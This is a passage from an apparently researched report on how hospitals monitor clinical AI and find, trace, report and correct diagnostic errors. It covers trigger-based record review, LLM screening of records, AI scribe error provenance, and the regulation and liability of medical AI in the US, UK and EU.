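An alarm is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions improvised their monitoring of models. IHI reports that some organisations now give each model three owners: a clinician who knows the patients, a data scientist who can interpret the figures and an IT specialist who runs the software. Each owner may wait for the others to act, so one of them should have the authority to switch the model off without calling a meeting.

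*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a rule that puts a model back into silent mode for retesting when a measure crosses its limit. If staff can't solve the problem, they roll the system back. Censinet suggests turning a suspended model on again only when staff have fixed the cause, the model has passed a new silent trial and its clinical owner agrees.

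Silent mode is often better than switching a model off, because the hospital keeps collecting predictions and can see whether the repair worked. But patients lose any benefit in the meantime. At 65% sensitivity, the model at the example hospital still finds 13 patients a month, and the staff might have overlooked some of them. Before setting the limit, the hospital should therefore estimate how many patients clinicians find without the model, which the first silent trial can show.

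With an LLM, the hospital can return to the previous version unless the supplier has withdrawn it. Partly because of this risk, Stanford built ChatEHR to work with models from several companies. Staff can then use the test cases to help choose a replacement.

### How common monitoring is, and what it costs

Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after release. This figure comes from manufacturers' reports, and a hospital may monitor a tool whose maker has no plan. It is also weak evidence about sepsis models or scribes, since about three-quarters of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 were for radiology.

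According to Censinet, less than 15% of healthcare organisations have structured monitoring. Censinet sells software for this purpose, so it has an interest in a low number, but other sources also describe limited monitoring. IHI found that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that no ready-made software can continuously track performance, compare groups of patients and detect drift. A clinical informatics chief in the interview study recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. With a yearly check, the fall from 80% to 65% could go undiscovered for twelve months, and the model would miss 36 additional patients in that time.

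Checking a deployed system costs far more in people's time than in computing. Stanford pays about $1,500 a month to run ChatEHR's chat window, or $0.16 per question, so rerunning 500 test cases at that price would cost $80. If the example hospital audits 150 records without alerts each month and each takes ten minutes, a reviewer needs 25 hours a month. At $120 an hour, the physician wage that Shah and colleagues use, this comes to $36,000 a year for one model and over $400,000 for twelve. Nurses or trained reviewers could do part of the work for less. Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as a particular difficulty for hospitals with limited resources.

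Hospitals that use the same model could pool their results. Six hospitals like the example would together see 120 patients with the disease in a month, enough to detect a fall in sensitivity to 65% in weeks instead of half a year. This only works if sensitivity falls at all six. If a new image format or a broken data feed affects just one hospital, its 3 additional misses a month would be hard to notice in the combined total of 24, so each hospital would still need its own chart.

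## How are individual errors found, reported and corrected?

Monitoring can show that a system has become less accurate, but it doesn't identify the patients who got a wrong diagnosis. To find them, hospitals search their records for events that often follow a misdiagnosis, using rules called electronic triggers. One trigger might list every patient whom the emergency department sent home and the hospital then admitted within three days. Clinicians read the listed records and decide whether anyone made a mistake.

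Reviewers usually look for a missed opportunity, a case where the evidence available at the time would have supported a correct or earlier diagnosis. This includes misses that did no harm, but not diseases that nobody could have recognised yet. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard form for this review, the Revised Safer Dx Instrument. The reviewer rates 12 statements about how the diagnosis was made on a scale from 1 to 7, then rates the whole case on the same scale. Only the overall rating decides the result, so the form still depends on the reviewer's judgment.

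### Patients who came back

*Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* (Mahajan, White and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a year of records from five US children's emergency departments. The triggers were a return visit that led to admission within ten days, a move to intensive care within 24 hours of admission, and death within 24 hours. Reviewers set aside 2,786 of the 2,937 flagged records after a quick look, for instance because a cold had turned into a chest infection. They reviewed the other 151 in full and found 76 missed opportunities, 54% of which harmed the child.

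Half of the fully reviewed records contained an error, but only 2.6% of all flagged records did. The researchers had expected 182 errors based on earlier studies. The quick look may have missed some errors, since only one person did it for each record.

*Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) tested two similar triggers on adults at nine Massachusetts hospitals and found errors more often. Narrower triggers do better still. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* (Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues, 2024) searched US veterans' records for people at risk of stroke who went home after an emergency visit for dizziness and were in hospital with a stroke or mini-stroke within 30 days. Nearly half of the records reviewed contained a missed opportunity for diagnosis, but this trigger finds only one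 kind of error.

Another method compares the emergency department's diagnosis code with a later one. The international code system is a branching tree, so software can count the steps between two codes. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues applied this method to 1,204 Swiss patients in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (2026). They flagged every pair of codes at least two steps apart, which left 263 cases to review. Physicians confirmed that the diagnoses differed in 101 of them.

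| What the search looks for | Records flagged and reviewed | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: return and admission, intensive care or death | 2,937 (151 in full) | 76 | 2.6% |
| Adults sent home, then admitted within 72 hours | 191 | 21 | 11% |
| Adults moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 97 | 18 | 19% |
| Abdominal pain and abnormal temperature, then hospital within 10 days | 104 | 31 | 30% |
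| Different emergency and later diagnosis codes | 263 | 101 (differences, not necessarily errors) | 38% |
| Dizziness, then a stroke or mini-stroke within 30 days | 82 | 39 | 48% |

In the Swiss study, the code comparison caught every difference that physicians had identified among the 1,204 patients. But the researchers assumed that a patient without documented follow-up care had the right diagnosis, and 303 patients had gone home without any. The comparison would flag the man whose blood clot the hospital recorded as pneumonia, because lung infections and clots are on different branches of the code hierarchy, but only after someone had diagnosed the clot. If his family doctor copied "pneumonia", the two codes would match and the comparison would miss the error.

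Most triggers also depend on a patient getting worse. None of those in the table would have found the false diabetes diagnosis in the healthy London man's record. To find errors like that, a hospital could search for diagnoses with no sign of the disease, such as diabetes in someone with normal blood sugar and no diabetes drugs.

### Headaches before strokes

Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE) is a way to estimate missed diagnoses from billing data without reading records. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014), Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues used an early form of it on 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states. They checked whether an emergency department had sent each patient home in the 30 days before admission, and with what diagnosis.

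In 2,243 cases (1.2%), the earlier diagnosis was a harmless headache or dizziness. Coincidence would not produce the pattern of these visits, although some of these people might have had an ordinary headache and then an unrelated stroke. Visits for dizziness were 2.4 times as common before a stroke as expected, and visits for headache 1.9 times. Both clustered in the last few days before the stroke, while visits for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month.

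Counting every earlier diagnosis other than a stroke or a related condition raises the share to 12.7%. The higher figure includes people who came in for something unrelated, so the true share probably lies between the two figures. Neither figure includes patients who died at home or never came back.

SPADE measures errors on average, and *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* points out that SPADE's results are hard to trace to individual patients. A hospital with 500 stroke admissions a year would also expect only about six that followed a visit for headache or dizziness, so it might need several years of data to tell whether a new AI tool had changed that number. Billing data would not show which doctors had used the tool.

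### LLMs that read records for errors

The physicians in Marks's study took a median of five minutes per record, so finding one missed opportunity took about 27 minutes in the intensive care group and 46 minutes among patients who had returned. The researchers therefore tested whether LLMs could read the records first. They gave six models the same 288 records, in which the physicians had found 39 missed opportunities. The table shows three of the models.

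| Model | Missed opportunities found | False flags among the other 249 records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 of 39 | 103 |
| GPT-5 | 18 of 39 | 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 of 39 | 31 |

Sonnet 4 found the most errors, perhaps partly because the researchers had used it to develop the prompt, but it agreed least with the individual physicians. GPT-5 mini agreed with them most, although it missed three-quarters of the errors. Errors were rare, so a program that never flagged anything would have matched the final verdict in 86% of cases. A hospital that chose a model for its agreement with doctors could therefore pick one that finds few errors.

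Marks and colleagues calculate that LLMs could have cut the reading time from 24 hours to 12.2 while still finding at least 80% of the errors. This is probably optimistic, because they chose the best model for each group of patients and set its threshold on the same records they used to calculate the saving. On the other hand, all six models now have successors, which may perform better. The physicians' verdicts were also an imperfect standard, since two reviewers of the same record disagreed in 18% of cases.

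Zimolzak and colleagues used machine learning on measurements, orders and other coded data instead of an LLM. Their best model raised the share of flagged dizziness cases that were true errors from 48% to 92%. The 92% figure includes the records used to train the model, so the share would probably be lower on new records. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes using several methods in sequence. An LLM would extract the diagnoses from the notes, SPADE would remove cases where the earlier symptom has no plausible link to the later disease, and further AI tools would examine the rest.

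Clinicians may overlook many of the errors in notes written by AI scribes. *One note in three* (2026), which counts the errors made by three AI scribes, cites a vendor's study of a set of AI notes. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor may benefit from the higher figure, and some of the automated findings may be wrong. But *One note in three* also used LLMs to find errors, and a physician confirmed 20 of the 21 findings in a sample. The physician was one of the paper's authors, though a clinician from outside the team confirmed all 12 findings in a second sample.

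### Tracing an error to the software

After finding an error, reviewers still have to work out where it came from. For a scribe's note, they need the conversation, the unedited draft and the signed note.

| Conversation | AI draft | Signed note | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | Chest pain | Chest pain | Software, and the clinician didn't catch it |
| No chest pain | No chest pain | Chest pain | Clinician |
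| Recording deleted | Chest pain | Chest pain | Unclear |
| No chest pain | Draft deleted | Chest pain | Unclear |

When an LLM suggests a diagnosis, the hospital needs a record of the text the LLM received, its full answer, the model version and the time the clinician saw the answer. Asking the same question again later is a poor substitute, because the supplier may have changed the model. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, also recommends recording any uncertainty the software displayed and the clinician's reason for overriding the software.

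Even with a complete log, a reviewer can't tell whether the clinician would have made the same mistake without the AI, unless the clinician wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

Hospitals also have to keep the logs long enough for errors to be found. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) says the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would cover most return visits, but the false "PE" in the 78-year-old man's record went unnoticed for almost ten years.

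### Patients who read their notes

Patients can compare a note with what they told the doctor, and US law now gives them access to their records. In a US survey of more than 22,000 people who had read their notes, about one in five reported a mistake, often a serious one. This is probably the 2020 survey mentioned in the first section. According to *Patients, clinicians and open notes*, the most common mistakes concerned diagnoses, medical history, drugs and test results. *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access* adds that some notes were about the wrong patient or the wrong side of the body.

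Smaller surveys found somewhat lower shares. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (18%) had noticed errors, some of which concerned only appointments. In *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 (12%) had found an error, though the paper notes that some reported errors may be disagreements between patient and doctor. It also cites the 2020 survey's finding that older patients and those in poorer health were twice as likely to report serious errors. These patients tend to have longer records and to be at greater risk of harm from a mistake.

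Some record systems let patients add comments. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* found that 590 of 1,655 comments (36%) concerned errors, missing information or disagreement. One patient wrote that the problem was in the left foot, not the right. Because this percentage is a share of comments, it doesn't show what share of records were wrong.

Getting a mistake corrected can be harder than finding it. Patients surveyed in *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* generally found it difficult to get corrections made, and one who asked a therapist to remove a description got no reply. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* cites a study in which 85% of patients who had contacted their physician about an error were satisfied with the outcome. However, the paper's counts, 231 of 331, come to 70%, and they leave out patients who never contacted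 anyone. The European Health Data Space, a set of EU rules on health records, will require member states to let people request corrections online. It entered into force in March 2025, but its main provisions apply only in later years.

### Where clinicians can report AI errors

Correcting one record doesn't stop the software from making the same mistake again, so someone also has to report the error. In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service for reporting faulty medical technology, to errors and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn hospitals, manufacturers and regulators if they identify a risk. ECRI says the US has no central, healthcare-specific system that tracks how often AI tools give wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient.

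ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to give an error rate. The 35% who were unsure may matter more, because people in these roles would be expected to know.

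Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Hospitals must report device-related deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes these reports, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because many events go unreported and nobody records how often each device was used. These reporting categories also suit a broken pump better than a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If a physician accepts the wrong diagnosis and the patient recovers slowly, there may be no obvious injury or malfunction to report.

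The FDA is now trying to directly measure the performance of AI devices, of which it has authorised more than 1,600. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to collect 12 months of data on these devices in US hospitals and publish the results. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results will not be available soon. Because the project covers only devices, it excludes many of the LLMs and scribes that write in medical records.

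In the UK, staff and patients can report faulty medical devices, including software, to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. NHS staff in England can record safety incidents in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) calls for national reporting of clinical risks caused by digital systems, and for hospitals to share their findings with one another and with suppliers.

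### Why a wrong suggestion rarely becomes a software report

Suppose that ten days later another hospital finds the clot in the man who was diagnosed with pneumonia. The physician there can see that a colleague missed the diagnosis, but she can't tell from the signed note that a scribe left out the flight or that an LLM ranked pneumonia first.

The emergency physician who used both tools may never hear about the clot. If he does, he will probably consider the missed diagnosis his own mistake, because he signed the note and chose the diagnosis. He may not remember what the LLM suggested. The LLM didn't obviously malfunction, since pneumonia was a reasonable first guess from the facts it had.

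Clinicians also fail to report many errors that don't involve AI. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites US government data showing that about half of patient safety events go unreported, which ECRI blames on complicated reporting systems and fear of the consequences. Khan and colleagues say diagnostic errors are especially hard to collect because many people still see them as a reflection of a doctor's skill or intelligence. Reporting an error caused by misleading software also requires doctors to admit that they believed the software.

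Khan and colleagues describe a hospital medicine service where reminders, time set aside for reflection and monthly progress reports increased the number of suspected diagnostic errors that physicians reported. Hospitals could also tell emergency physicians their patients' final diagnoses, and ask on every incident form whether AI had drafted or suggested anything.

### Correcting every copy

The most urgent step is to treat the disease that the patient actually has and tell the patient about the mistake. Staff then have to find everywhere the wrong diagnosis has gone. For the man with the clot, this would mean at least the following:

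| Copy of "pneumonia" | Correction |
|---|---|
| Emergency and ward notes | Add a dated correction and leave the original text visible |
| Problem list | Mark the entry as an error and add the clot |
| Discharge letter | Send a new letter that clearly replaces the old one |
| Billing code | Amend the code and, if necessary, the claim |
| Family doctor's record | Ask the practice to correct its own copy |
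| Research and training data | Correct the label before the next use |

Deleting the original text from the record would destroy the evidence of why doctors gave the treatment they did. The hospital should contact the family doctor and any specialist directly, because a new letter can look like a duplicate of the old one. It should also check that the family doctor's record has changed, since the hospital usually can't edit it.

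A correction in a note can reintroduce the error. The physician who discovered the false "PE" wrote that the patient had never had a pulmonary embolism. A simple search for "pulmonary embolism" will still find that sentence, and a summariser that drops "never" will repeat the false diagnosis. Correcting the problem list and codes is therefore safer than only adding a sentence to the note. Staff can then run the summariser again and check whether the old diagnosis reappears.

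The hospital also has to look for other patients with the same error. Suppose an AI scribe dropped the word "not" from one note, and the same version of the software wrote 10,000 notes. If staff check 300 of the others at random and find no such error, the true rate is probably below 1%, but up to 100 notes could still be wrong. Staff would probably find more of them for the same effort by searching for notes in which a diagnosis conflicts with the test results.

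### Labels on AI text

This search is possible only if the hospital knows which notes the scribe wrote. Provenance is the stored information about who or what wrote an entry and from which source. A useful provenance label would give the tool and its version, the source document, the date, and the person who reviewed the text. The words "generated by Annie AI" in the London record supplied part of this information.

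It is unclear how many hospitals and practices label AI text. A label can disappear when someone copies a sentence into a new note, or when a doctor adds a diagnosis from an AI draft to the problem list. To prevent this, the record system would have to attach the label to each statement and copy it with the text.

Visible labels may not make readers more careful for long. If software drafts nearly every note, readers will see the label so often that they will learn to ignore it. A label on the whole note also doesn't show which sentences the doctor rewrote and which nobody checked. Links from each statement to its source, like those at NYU Langone and Duke, are more helpful to a doctor with a specific doubt. The hidden version and date mainly help people who investigate errors.

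### Who has to monitor and report

In the US, the duties depend largely on whether software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is generally not a device if it doesn't analyse images or signals and clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Minnesota Medical Association (MMA, 2026) points out that some clinical decision support therefore falls outside FDA oversight, and that no national policy governs AI that isn't a device. Cognizant gives the example of Epic's sepsis model, which the FDA had not cleared. Only the hospitals that used the model were responsible for overseeing it.

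The rule assumes that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so. The experiments with planted errors give reason to doubt this.

States are adding their own rules. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that from January 2027, California will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI tools. A hospital could comply with this requirement and still not know how often its software is wrong.

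In the UK, the MHRA published guidance on scribes in August 2026. According to The Next Web, software that only transcribes a conversation is not a medical device, but software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be one. The Next Web argues that this gives companies a reason to market their scribes as simple transcribers to avoid a regulatory process. The distinction also leaves a safety gap, because software that only transcribes can still create a false diagnosis, for example by dropping "null" from "null demyelination".

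The EU's AI Act will impose broader duties on organisations that use high-risk AI. They will have to monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it and, according to Cognizant, immediately inform the provider and the authorities of any serious incident. An amendment has delayed these duties until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, AI that counts as a medical device remains subject to the EU's existing device rules.

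### Who is responsible for an accepted error

A November 2 brief from the American Medical Association (AMA) gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties for clinical AI (reported by Vaidya, 2026, in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In the AMA's view, protecting patients from AI harm should not fall to doctors who have no control over how others build and install the software. An AMA framework from October assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (summarised by Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

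On November 9 the AMA adopted a more specific policy. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA wants laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or don't follow its recommendation. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable if a defective AI product harms a patient. These are the AMA's goals, not current law.

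Others put more of the responsibility on the physician. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, the panellist Curtis says that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also wants developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do. A practical argument for this view is that the physician is often the only one of the three parties who can examine the patient and ask another question, and might check less carefully if someone else were liable.

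But physicians won't notice every error just because they are held responsible. In the paediatric trial, they missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. The developer could have reduced the number of these errors, and the hospital could have measured how many went unnoticed. The AMA's division of responsibility makes more sense here, even though the AMA represents physicians and has an interest in limiting their liability.

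Its November policy would protect a doctor who rejects an LLM's advice and make the vendor liable for a defective product. It still doesn't settle who is liable in a common situation, when a doctor accepts wrong advice from an LLM that is not clearly defective. The emergency physician who missed the clot accepted the LLM's advice, and ranking pneumonia first for a patient with cough and fever is not clearly a defect.
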